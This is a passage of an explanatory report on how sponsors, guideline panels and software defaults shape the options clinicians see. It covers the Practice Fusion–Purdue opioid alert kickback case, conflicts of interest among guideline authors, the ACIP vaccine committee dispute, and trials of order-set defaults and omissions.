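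As a second piece of evidence, Practice Fusion told Purdue in December 2016 that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began, most of all in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine. A comparison over time is less affected by differences between doctors, but the company's charts showed each type's relative share. The extended-release share would also have risen if doctors had cut back on immediate-release opioids and changed nothing else. That is possible, given the strong pressure at the time to prescribe fewer opioids.

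A poster that the companies presented at a public symposium does not show that the alert reduced opioid prescribing. According to the *Information*, the poster reported that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, but the alert had also led doctors to record many more plans. If the total grew by more than about 64%, the number of plans mentioning opioids rose even as the share fell. These figures also cover care plans, not prescriptions, and the poster gave no figures for extended-release prescribing, which Purdue had paid to increase.

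The alert probably raised extended-release prescribing, though nobody can say by how much. Prompts and list changes have changed prescribing in other cases, as with the New Jersey insurer's "preferred brands" message, and this alert reached far more doctors. Practice Fusion could have measured the effect by first switching the alert on for a random half of its practices, which would have cost little.

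The December presentation also compared five types of drug by whether patients' pain scores fell afterwards. Extended-release opioids came last, with scores falling in 39.17% of patients, and second to last among patients with chronic pain. Doctors may have given these opioids to the patients who were hardest to treat, so the ranking does not prove that the drugs worked less well. According to the court papers, this comparison was the only evidence on patients' pain that the companies discussed at the meeting. It gave them no reason to promote extended-release opioids, but the alert ran for more than two years afterwards.

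A Purdue lawyer at the same meeting pointed out that the programme lacked a proper legal review, and considered pausing it. The review that followed was of little use because the papers gathered for it did not explain the programme's commercial purpose. Practice Fusion's account manager, the only employee to earn a commission on the deal, had gathered them.

### Applying anti-kickback law to an alert

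The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully solicit or receive payment for recommending or arranging the purchase of anything a federal health programme may pay for. Prosecutors treated the alert as the recommendation and Purdue's $959,700 as the payment. Federal programmes such as Medicare had paid for some of the resulting prescriptions.

On this reading, the crime was the exchange itself, so prosecutors did not have to show how many extra prescriptions doctors wrote, and the weak evidence on prescribing was not a serious obstacle. It also did not matter that the menu named a class of drugs rather than a brand.

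In the civil case, the government argued that under the False Claims Act, a bill sent to a federal programme for a prescription tainted by a kickback is a false claim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* applies this argument to fourteen sponsored alert arrangements that Practice Fusion made with drug makers between November 2013 and August 2017. The government alleged that sponsors had helped to choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria that triggered them and sometimes drafted the wording. It said that in at least one case, Practice Fusion's own legal department had described the guidance as "not the gold standard".

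Practice Fusion did not admit the allegations about the thirteen arrangements other than Purdue's. Those arrangements may be the more worrying part of the case, since they suggest that selling influence over alerts was a regular line of business. But the public cannot check this, because the published documents give no details of them, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*.

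Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in total, made up of a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, the forfeiture of Purdue's $959,700, and a civil settlement of about $118.6 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* explains that the civil settlement also covered claims that Practice Fusion had misled the body that certified its software, so the total is not a measure of the harm the pain alert did. The same announcement calls the case the first criminal action against an EHR vendor.

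The law applies only where there is a payment and a product that a federal programme may buy, so it does not cover a hospital that trims its own order set to save money.

### How the drug maker's name came out

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) required Practice Fusion to publish the underlying documents. Prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the company kept to the agreement's terms. More than 400 documents went online, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The agreement also required the company to black out anything that would identify the drug maker, so doctors who had used the alert could read the emails without official confirmation of who had paid for the alert.

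That confirmation came in October 2020, when the Justice Department announced that Purdue would plead guilty to charges that included conspiring to break the anti-kickback law in its dealings with Practice Fusion. Purdue entered the plea in November.

Steven Mack, Practice Fusion's director of national accounts in 2015 and 2016, pleaded guilty to obstructing the government's investigation by deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*, March 2021). In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation, a $20,000 fine and community service (the health department's inspector general, HHS-OIG, *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine*, 2024).

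The settlement also required Practice Fusion to hire an outside body to oversee its sponsored alerts, but that body resigned. Prosecutors alleged that the company had denied it adequate access to information and witnesses, failed to pay some of its expenses and then failed to replace it. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement, but in March 2022 it accepted a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension of the agreement, according to *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont).

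### A procedure for tracing a menu

Six questions would have exposed the pain alert, and they apply just as well to an AI system's action space or source documents.

| Question | Records that answer it | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid, and from which budget? | Contract, invoices, the sponsor's budget approval | Purdue's marketing department |
| Who wrote the first draft? | Earliest draft, with names and job titles | Practice Fusion's clinical staff |
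| Who edited it, and when? | Version history, and the emails behind each change | Purdue's marketers had extended-release opioids added about a month before the contract took effect |
| Which source does the menu cite, and what did the setter drop from it? | The source itself, beside the finished screen; written reasons for each omission | A quality measure and a journal article; the article's safety precautions disappeared |
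| What makes the menu appear? | Trigger rules; any messages promoting the menu | Repeated pain scores of 4 or more, or chronic pain and a completed questionnaire |
| How did the parties measure success? | Sales forecasts, meeting notes, reports to the sponsor | More prescriptions, and switches to extended-release opioids |

A reviewer needs to know which of a company's budgets is funding an alert, because the medical department may have reasons to fund it that the marketing department does not share. The contract stated openly that Purdue would be "the funding source", so a reviewer who asked only who was paying would have got a true answer and perhaps stopped there. The money was to come in equal shares from all three of Purdue's opioid brands.

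Several other phrases in the contract would have reassured a careful reader.

- It promised to follow "national evidenced-based guidelines" and described its attachments as the "gold standard". What it attached was Clinical Quality Measure 131, which requires a documented follow-up plan when a patient has pain. A plan to prescribe opioids satisfies that measure as well as any other plan does. The alert did not even follow the measure fully, because it asked for a plan only when pain was chronic or had passed the threshold more than once.
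- It promised not to encourage the use of any product specific to Purdue. This was literally true of the menu, which named no brand. But Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it stood to gain from almost any growth in that market.
- It described the programme as "directed at" treatment with immediate-release opioids and long-term anti-inflammatories. A reviewer might have taken these for the treatments that the alert supported. In the sales pitch, patients on immediate-release opioids were the ones to move to something else.

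The emails and forecasts contradicted all this, but a hospital choosing software has no power to demand them. It can, however, ask the vendor to create better records. The compliance rules Practice Fusion accepted are a useful model. Its parent company, Allscripts (2020), published them in an investor filing. The rules required each sponsor to guarantee that no marketing money or marketing staff had been involved. They barred sponsors from any role in an alert's design, wording, triggers or choice of guideline, and barred Practice Fusion from using an expected increase in a sponsor's sales to sell alerts. If an alert left out part of a relevant guideline, the chief clinical officer had to record why. A buyer could put similar terms into a purchase contract and ask to see the resulting documents.

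These rules cover only alerts that an outside sponsor funds, so they would miss a vendor that favoured its own products. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) made Practice Fusion keep every version of its code used in government-related testing or certification, but an auditor also needs the drafts between those versions, since the decisive edit to the pain alert was in a draft. Because guarantees can also be false, it is safer to get the same record from both the vendor and the sponsor, and not through whoever sold the deal.

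Two of the six questions can be answered without inside records. From July 2016, any doctor who used Practice Fusion could have compared the drop-down menu with the CDC guideline and seen that the guideline ranked the treatments while the menu did not. Someone with a test account could also have entered a few invented patients to find out roughly which pain scores triggered the menu. Neither check would have revealed Purdue's role, but either could have prompted questions about the alert years before prosecutors filed charges.

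The person comparing the menu with its source should know the field and have no stake in the result. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor. The comparison assumes that the guideline is sound, but the panels that write guidelines can have conflicts of interest too.

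## Checking the guidelines that supply the options

Doctors could have compared the menu in the Practice Fusion pain alert with a guideline. But this kind of comparison will not reveal a menu's bias if the bias comes from the guideline itself.

### From guideline to menu

A guideline panel usually begins by choosing questions that each name a type of patient, a treatment and an alternative. Reviewers then collect and assess the relevant studies, and the panel turns the results into recommendations, often by voting. Many panels grade their recommendations with a system called GRADE. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) explains that a strong recommendation means almost all fully informed patients would choose the treatment. A weak one means that most would, but a minority would not. GRADE also rates the certainty of the evidence, from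 very low to high.

A hospital committee, vendor or AI developer then converts the recommendations into software. In an order set, a strong recommendation might reasonably become a ticked box and a weak one an unticked box. An alert needs an exact rule for when to appear. An AI system that retrieves passages may pick up a recommendation but miss its grade, or the authors' financial interests, because these are on another page.

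Whoever converts a guideline into code also has to fill in anything the panel left vague. Lima and colleagues contrast two COVID-19 guidelines. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended corticosteroids for patients with severe or critical disease, which a programmer could code almost as written. Another panel recommended the antiviral remdesivir without saying how ill the patient should be. To code that recommendation, someone has to decide which patients' doctors will see the drug, and that decision is worth a lot of money to its manufacturer.

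### Where a panel member's interest can enter

Xun, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* that conflicts of interest can affect every step of producing a guideline, from choosing the panel to promoting the finished document. The choice of question may be the hardest step to check afterwards, because a panel that never asks about a treatment will not recommend it and will give readers no argument to dispute.

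The choice of comparison matters too. Drug trials often compare a drug with a placebo, but doctors choose between real treatments. If a drug beats placebo but not its rivals, a panel member with ties to its maker has a reason to prefer the placebo comparison. Lima and colleagues give an example of a missing comparison, though they don't suggest that anyone's interests caused it. For children in septic shock, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended drugs that raise blood pressure, but did not rank them. An international panel preferred adrenaline and noradrenaline to dopamine. A menu built from the NICE recommendation alone could list dopamine as equal to the other two.

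Panels also choose which outcomes count. A drug may increase how much blood the heart pumps without helping patients live longer or feel better, and a panel that relies on the increase in pumping will make the drug look more useful than it is. Leaving out harms has the same effect.

The last step is to check the strength of the recommendation. Lima and colleagues treat a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence as a warning sign, with a few exceptions such as life-threatening illness. A doctor reading the guideline can weigh the word "strong" or "weak", but in an order set that word may determine whether the drug is pre-selected.

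A guideline can also mislead because it is old. In 2021 the European Society of Cardiology did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs, for one common type of heart failure. Trials published soon after the panel's deadline showed that the drugs kept such patients out of hospital, but the society had still not changed its recommendation in February 2023. A menu based on it would have left out a useful treatment for more than a year.

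### How common conflicts are

Danish doctors need official permission before they take payment from a drug company, and the authorities publish a list of those who have it. Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013), in *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, searched the list for the 254 people who wrote 45 drug guidelines for Danish medical societies. They found company ties for 135 of them (53%), compared with about 8.5% of all Danish doctors. At least one author had a tie in 43 of the 45 guidelines. Only one guideline declared any conflicts, for three authors, so readers could not learn about the other 132 from the guidelines.

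The 53% is approximate. It includes ties to companies whose drugs may have been unrelated to the guideline, but leaves out conference travel and one-off speaking fees, which the list does not cover.

Many organisations that publish guidelines also take company money. For *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016), Campsall, Colizza and colleagues surveyed 95 national and international organisations and searched their websites. Sixty of them (63%) received funds from drug or device companies. Only four of the 290 guidelines that the organisations had placed in a US database in 2012 included a statement about the organisation's finances.

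Newer studies check guideline authors against payment databases, such as Open Payments, the US government's record of what drug and device companies pay doctors. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) looked up 149 doctors who had declared no financial interests when writing guidelines for the American Academy of Ophthalmology. The database showed payments to 81 of them (54%). In Japan, *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Murayama, 2023) found that all 27 people who wrote the 2020 rheumatoid arthritis guideline had received personal payments from drug companies. They received $3.68 million in total over five years, with a median of about $102,000 per person.

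Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence*, judged the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline less harshly. They found the guideline authors' declarations mostly accurate, apart from one undeclared research payment of more than $10,000. The study reports that 12 of the 25 guideline authors (48%) had received industry payments over three years. However, the payments database covered only the 15 who were US-based doctors, so the share among those who could be checked was 80%.

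Authors can also give inconsistent declarations across guidelines. In *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) found that 20 of 48 people who had worked on more than one Canadian guideline gave declarations that did not match. Some may have formed new ties between guidelines, and journals have different disclosure requirements. Still, anyone building a menu should search for the authors' names when a guideline lists no conflicts.

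### Whether conflicts change recommendations

Showing that these ties change what panels recommend is much harder. The best summary is a systematic review, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020). It pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines and found that guidelines with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour a drug or device as those without. That is about one extra favourable guideline in nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data fit anything from a slightly lower chance of a favourable recommendation to a much higher one.

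Even a precise figure would not prove that the money caused the difference, because most of the studies in the review compared documents about different drugs or different patients. Companies tend to hire experts in fields where they have promising products, and panels in those fields might have more to recommend even if nobody had paid their members. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

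The result is still worth taking seriously. The review found an association of similar size in the reports of advisory committees, which help regulators decide whether to approve a product. Committee members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval, and the 17,816 votes gave a much narrower interval, from 1.07 to 1.21. Pooling guidelines with three other kinds of document gave 1.26 again, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Many of the studies relied on authors' own declarations of conflicts. If some of the "unconflicted" authors had undeclared ties, as nearly all the conflicted Danish authors did, the comparison would tend to understate any real effect.

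So financial ties probably make a favourable recommendation somewhat more likely. Such a recommendation can still be right, and none of these figures measures how many patients got a worse treatment as a result.

Studies of single fields have not settled the matter. *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2013) examined 13 diabetes guidelines. On average, 30% of a guideline's authors had a financial interest in a company whose patented drug it recommended, but there was no significant link between authors' interests and the drugs recommended. The sample was small and the data came from declarations. The researchers also counted a drug as recommended if the panel thought it suitable for any group of patients. This measure would miss a panel moving a drug from third choice to first, which could matter a great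 deal once someone turned the guideline into an ordered list. The study appears to be one of the four in the pooled estimate, so it should not count as separate evidence against that estimate.

Individual votes on guideline panels are rarely available, but those of a Japanese gout panel are. Members who had received between ¥500,000 and ¥5 million from industry could join the panel's discussion but not vote. In *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members*, Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023) asked the eight members with relevant ties to vote anyway, as an experiment, on three questions about drugs that lower uric acid. These eight voted in the same direction as the 18 members without ties, and were sometimes more strongly against the drugs. For patients with heart failure, four of the eight chose an outright recommendation against the drugs, compared with two of the 18.

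This is weak reassurance, because the eight knew that their votes would be analysed but would not count. They could also join the discussion, so the two groups may have voted alike because the eight had persuaded their colleagues. Three of the paper's ten authors declare payments from industry.

### Whether to bar members with industry ties

Bindslev and colleagues would keep authors with conflicts of interest off guideline panels, or at least minimise their influence. They answer the objection that this would exclude the people who know most by arguing that speaking for a company or sitting on its advisory board serves no academic purpose, and that experts can refuse such roles. They would also appoint more methodologists, who specialise in judging evidence and rarely have company ties. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a summary of the 2020 review,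 advises doctors and patients to rely mainly on guidelines whose authors have no financial conflicts.

The reply works better for some ties than for others. Of the 135 Danish authors with conflicts of interest, 77 were paid speakers or teachers, but 65 had research ties. Companies fund many drug trials, and a doctor who refused to work on those trials might know less about the drugs. A panel could still question a doctor with research ties without giving them a vote.

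Another objection is that money is only one of several interests. A researcher may have built a career on one theory, and a specialist may believe in the procedure that specialists perform. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, report suggestions that such interests matter more than money, but they found no studies that had measured them. The main evidence since then, included in Nejstgaard and colleagues' review, is a study of 12 breast-screening guidelines. Panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but with so few guidelines the confidence interval was wide (0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study does not clearly separate the effect of belief from that of money.

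The objection is a good argument for mixed panels but a poor one for tolerating company fees, because experts can turn down a speaking fee but can't give up having opinions. Panels also can't rely on members to judge their own impartiality. In an older survey cited in the 2011 review, 7% of guideline authors thought industry ties had influenced their own recommendations, but 19% thought they had influenced their colleagues'.

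A sensible rule would let experts with ties give evidence to the panel but not chair it, draft its recommendations or vote on them. Stricter rules may change what panels recommend. In the study by Campsall and colleagues, each additional conflict rule that an organisation reported was associated with 9% fewer positive recommendations about patented products and 32% more negative ones. The study found no such pattern for drugs and devices in general, as one might expect if the rules mainly restrained support for products that a single company sells. But organisations that adopt many rules may be more sceptical to begin with.

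### What guideline bodies require

Nearly all guideline bodies ask panel members to declare their interests, but fewer explain how they handle conflicts. Xun and colleagues reviewed 54 conflict-of-interest policies that organisations had published by September 2021. All 54 required disclosure, but only 35 covered how to manage a conflict and only 19 defined one. According to Nejstgaard and colleagues, WHO, NICE and the US Preventive Services Task Force also try to limit the number of panel members with conflicts and the role those members play.

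Campsall and colleagues asked organisations which specific rules they had, and 60 replied.

| Rule | Organisations reporting it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Members declare financial interests | 59 |
| The guideline includes members' conflicts | 55 |
| Companies may not fund the guideline directly | 47 |
| Most members must be free of conflicts | 41 |
| Companies may not review the guideline before release | 40 |
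| The chair must be free of conflicts | 39 |
| Conflicted members do not discuss, draft or vote on related recommendations | 36 |
| There is a procedure for breaches | 15 |

Organisations that had a rule did not always follow it. Of the 41 that required most panel members to have no conflicts of interest, 25 had published a guideline for which most panel members declared company ties. Some of the 25 may have adopted the rule after publishing the guideline, since the guidelines dated from 2012 and the survey began in December 2013.

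A disclosure rule can miss payments if it covers too short a period. The American Diabetes Association asked its guideline authors about the previous year only. Eight of the 2021 guideline's authors had payments on record for that year, but 12 had them over three years, the period that several other societies use.

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), whose guidelines are the most widely used in US cancer care, bars panel members from receiving more than $20,000 a year from one company or $50,000 from all companies together. Research funding, meals and travel do not count toward these limits. *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* (Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2024) compared the panels for 20 common cancers with the Open Payments database. Between 3% and 6% of members appeared to exceed a limit in each year from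 2014 to 2019. The true share may be lower, because the NCCN has said that about half of apparent breaches come from incorrect or misleading entries.

Enforcement seems to have improved after researchers publicised such breaches in 2016. In 2014 and 2015, about four in five members who exceeded a limit stayed for at least another full year. From 2017 to 2020, fewer than half did, compared with about nine in ten members who had not exceeded a limit. The NCCN was less successful at screening new members. Of the 330 who joined between 2017 and 2021, 18 had apparently exceeded a limit in the year before they started.

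A rule can also work quickly when a central body enforces it. Shnier and colleagues report that after Germany's association of medical societies required panels to publish their declarations in 2010, the share of guidelines with disclosures rose from 8% to 95% by 2011.

### When a government replaces the panel

A government can change a menu by changing who sits on the panel. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the CDC. Recommendations that the CDC adopts influence the schedules doctors follow and what insurers cover. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme will pay for.

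In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced the committee's members, saying that conflicts of interest had compromised it. That September the new committee recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*).

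IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes what followed. Its publisher, the Infectious Diseases Society of America, is one of several organisations that sued over the new members' qualifications, appointment process and recommendations.

- In January 2026 the federal government overhauled the childhood vaccine schedule.
- In March a court blocked the changes to the schedule and to the committee's membership.
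- In June a new charter narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines.
- By the time of the society's autumn conference, the court order had left the committee unable to meet.

As of November 2026 the dispute was unresolved, and the health department was accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

Conflicts of interest are a real problem on advisory committees, and the usual remedy is to keep the affected member out of the relevant vote. Replacing the whole committee is a crude remedy, and it gives whoever appoints the new panel far more influence over its menu of options than a company gets by paying one member. Checking the new members' finances would not detect that influence, so a reviewer needs to ask who chose them and why.

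Medical societies responded by publishing their own vaccine recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", because the societies lack the resources to replace the federal committee. Vaccines for Children also does not have to pay for the vaccines the societies recommend.

As a result, "the recommended schedule" no longer identifies a single document for software to follow. Somebody at the vendor or hospital has to decide whether vaccine prompts follow the federal schedule or a society's, and that person becomes a menu setter. An AI system that stored the January schedule and never updated it would still retrieve that schedule after the court blocked it. Buyers should ask their vendor which schedule the prompts follow, when it last changed and who approved the change.

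A stalled committee can also keep new options off the menu. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, reported in September that the Food and Drug Administration had recently approved a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults. Software that lists only vaccines with a current federal recommendation could omit such a vaccine as long as the committee cannot meet, even though nobody has decided against it.

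### A checklist before coding a guideline

The first four checks adapt questions that Lima and colleagues suggest doctors ask. The others follow from the evidence on conflicts and appointments.

1. **Options.** List the feasible treatments that the panel never assessed, and decide separately whether each belongs on the menu.
2. **Outcomes.** Check that the panel considered results that patients care about, including harms.
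3. **Date.** Find out when the evidence search ended, whether later trials have changed the answer and whether the guideline is still in force.
4. **Strength.** Look for strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence. Carry each grade into the software, and do not pre-select a treatment on a weak recommendation.
5. **Authors.** Search a payments database for every author, covering at least the previous three years, whatever the guideline declares.
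6. **Votes.** Find out whether the chair or any voting member had ties to the maker of a recommended product, or earns a living from a recommended procedure.
7. **Control.** Establish who funds the organisation and who appoints the panel.
8. **Second opinion.** Compare the recommendations with those of a panel that has different funders and members. Where they disagree, ask someone independent to read the evidence before coding either version.

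## Estimating how far defaults, omissions and layout move clinicians

A menu setter who starts from a sound guideline still decides which boxes the software ticks by default, which options it leaves out and how it arranges the rest. The effects of these decisions range from almost nothing to changing what half of all patients receive. Researchers call such design decisions "nudges" when they steer people without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive.

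### Defaults

The clearest evidence comes from Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania, the hospital mentioned earlier that pre-selected a blood test after transfusions and then undid the change. *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* (Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2015) compared three periods there. When the order set for platelet transfusions offered a follow-up platelet count as an unticked box, doctors ordered the count with 7.0% of transfusions. The rate rose to 59.4% when the hospital ticked the box in advance, and fell to 7.5% when it unticked the box about three months later.

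The reversal makes the causal case much stronger. In an ordinary before-and-after study, the cause could be something else that happened at the same time, such as a new group of junior doctors or a run of sicker patients. At Hershey, any such cause would have had to start when the hospital ticked the box and stop when the hospital unticked it. The advice on when to do the test did not change during the study. The fall to 7.5% also suggests that three months of ordering the test had not persuaded doctors that they needed it.

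The hospital unticked the box because clinicians feared that the extra blood draws, often through tubes into large veins, would cause infections, a risk nobody had considered when choosing the default. Olson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be larger at a teaching hospital, where trainees place most of the orders. They counted only tests that doctors ordered within five minutes of the transfusion. Doctors may previously have ordered some of these tests separately, so total testing may have risen by less than the measured increase.

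Opioid prescriptions have usually responded less to defaults. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in the Bronx, New York, either to keep their existing default, usually 30 tablets or a blank field, or to have a default of 10 tablets on new opioid prescriptions. The trial covered one new prescription for each of 21,331 patients.

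At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. But it also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, probably because of the general pressure to prescribe fewer opioids. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated effect of the default was 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). A before-and-after study of only the sites with the new default would have reported 15.8 points, about twice as much.

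The evidence that patients got fewer tablets on average is weaker. The estimated reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription appears only after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted average fell further at the sites without the new default (from 45.1 to 34.7 tablets) than at the sites with it (from 32.2 to 25.3). Repeat prescriptions did not rise significantly overall. In an exploratory analysis, however, the default increased them more among patients on the most tightly controlled opioids than among other patients, so 10 tablets may have been too few for some.

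Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, studied one new default at two New York organisations. When a doctor typed in an opioid, the software filled in 12 pills, a three-day supply. At an academic practice where about 12% of new prescriptions were already that small, the share immediately rose by 11 percentage points, after allowing for the existing trend. At a group of community clinics where 44% were already that small, the estimated rise was 7 points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 17. The abstract gives a larger rise at the academic practice, from 12% to 31%, but the 11-point estimate fits better with the number of prescriptions, because the practice wrote only 63% more of these small prescriptions in the six months after the change than in the six months before.

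Ancker and colleagues suggest that the default did less at the community clinics because fewer prescriptions were left to change. A simple formula helps to check this. Suppose a share p of orders would match the new default anyway, and the default changes a share s of the rest. The rise is then

$$s(1-p)$$

Here s can be called the take-up. The table below shows the calculated take-up for these studies and for others described in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) and in *Details Matter*, an article on why some nudges to clinicians fail.

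| New default | Orders that would match it anyway (p) | Rise, in percentage points | Take-up (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic version of a drug | 40% | 56 | 93% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash in intensive care | 55.3% | 35.1 | 79% |
| Weighing patients admitted with asthma | 79.2% | 15.6 | 75% |
| Letting asthma patients use the activity centre | 84.1% | 11.2 | 70% |
| Platelet count after a transfusion | 7.0% | 52.4 | 56% |
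| Breathing tests for asthma patients | 18.8% | 37.1 | 46% |
| 10 opioid tablets, Bronx | 46.5% | 7.6 | 14% |
| 12 opioid pills, community clinics | 44% | 7.3 | 13% |
| 12 opioid pills, academic practice | 12% | 11.2 | 13% |

Take-up was almost the same at the academic practice and the community clinics. This supports Ancker and colleagues' explanation, although the estimate for the clinics is too imprecise to prove it. The three asthma orders, which one hospital changed together, show the same pattern. Breathing tests rose most in percentage points because they had the most room to rise, even though their take-up was the lowest of the three.

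Clinicians accepted defaults much more often for tests, routine care and generic drugs than for opioid quantities. A doctor has little reason to untick a box for a harmless test, but many doctors have firm views on how many opioid tablets a patient needs. The opioid studies adjusted for existing trends and most of the others did not, which may explain part of the gap, although a trend cannot explain the results for platelet counts.

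### Why doctors accept a default

Opioid defaults can also have large effects. In October 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital cut the default prescription after tonsil surgery in patients aged 12 to 25 from 30 doses to 12, and deliberately did not announce the change. The share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45 percentage points compared with a similar group of patients whose surgeons did not get the new default, so at least 45% of prescriptions must have followed it.

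Chua, Thorne and colleagues then interviewed 16 of the 20 eligible surgeons and trainees for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (2023). None had noticed the new default, although ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses. Several of those ten wrongly believed that the default had not changed what they prescribed.

Many of the doctors treated the default as advice. One trainee said, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic", the hospital's record system. Another assumed that the people who built the order set were smarter and had used data. Others mentioned time, since a trainee hurrying between operations is unlikely to change a number that looks reasonable. A senior surgeon thought that defaults guided busy trainees but did not think they had the same effect on senior surgeons.

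These explanations deserve some caution because people cannot reliably say why they accepted something they never noticed. The interviewer had also led the study of the new default, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The finding that the surgeons hadn't noticed the change is more secure, because they had no obvious reason to hide it if they had.

If doctors read a default as expert advice, a menu setter with something to sell benefits from trust that others earned through careful work. The surgeons became more supportive when they heard that the hospital had based the default of 12 on what patients actually used. They cared where the default came from but had not known to ask. Some also said they had seen obviously wrong defaults, such as a single dose, but a default that is only slightly too high is more likely to go unchallenged.

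### What the trials of defaults add up to

Reviews disagree about how reliable defaults are, largely because they include different kinds of study. Raban and colleagues examined 24 nudges in hospital record systems, and all nine changes to defaults produced the result the hospital wanted. But only one of the 18 studies in the review was a randomised trial, and only one had a low risk of bias.

*Effectiveness of clinician directed default nudges* (2025) included only randomised trials aimed at reducing unnecessary care and found six, with inconsistent results. Cutting the default frequency of scans during palliative radiotherapy probably prevented many unnecessary scans, but it was unclear whether lower default doses reduced the overuse of risky drugs in older patients. Across three pooled trials of a 10-tablet opioid default, the share of patients who received large packs fell by 14 percentage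 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 51 points to a rise of 23.

Lowering an opioid default increased overuse on one occasion. A default can increase small prescriptions as well as reduce large ones. In one hospital study in Raban and colleagues' review, the software began suggesting a quantity for opioid prescriptions at discharge, having previously suggested none. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the average number of tablets did not change significantly. Some doctors who would have prescribed fewer than 10 may have accepted the suggestion.

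Active choice, in which no option is preselected, has had moderate effects. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that prompts to accept or cancel an order raised orders for colonoscopies and mammograms by about 12 percentage points and flu vaccinations by about 7. In a randomised trial that emailed doctors a list of patients eligible for statins, prescribing rose by 4 points, which could have been due to chance.

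### Omissions

Average starch use in the Bristol intensive care unit fell by 96% after the template changed, a bigger relative change than most defaults have produced. However, Herbert and colleagues compared about five months before the change with more than three and a half years after it, so anything else that turned doctors against starch before November 2012 would add to the template's apparent effect.

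Medical opinion did change during that time. In 2012 two large trials, 6S and CHEST, linked starch solutions to a greater need for dialysis in intensive care patients. They came too late to explain any fall in 2009, but could have helped keep use low at the end of the study. Raban and colleagues rate the fuller analysis of the Bristol data at serious risk of bias. An auditor assessing a claim like this should check whether monthly use fell suddenly in the month of the change, which would suggest the menu was responsible, or declined steadily, which would suggest changing opinion.

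Other removals have had smaller effects. The figures below come from Raban and colleagues' review.

| What the hospital removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Combination opioids, from the order set for use after caesareans | Median opioid dose per stay fell by 75% |
| Three urine tests, from a window of frequently ordered tests | Urine cultures fell by 47% |
| A daily blood test, from an order set | Routine tests per patient per day fell from 4.99 to 4.02 |
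| The option to order a blood test once and have it repeat daily | Tests fell by 8.5%, then returned to their old level within a year |

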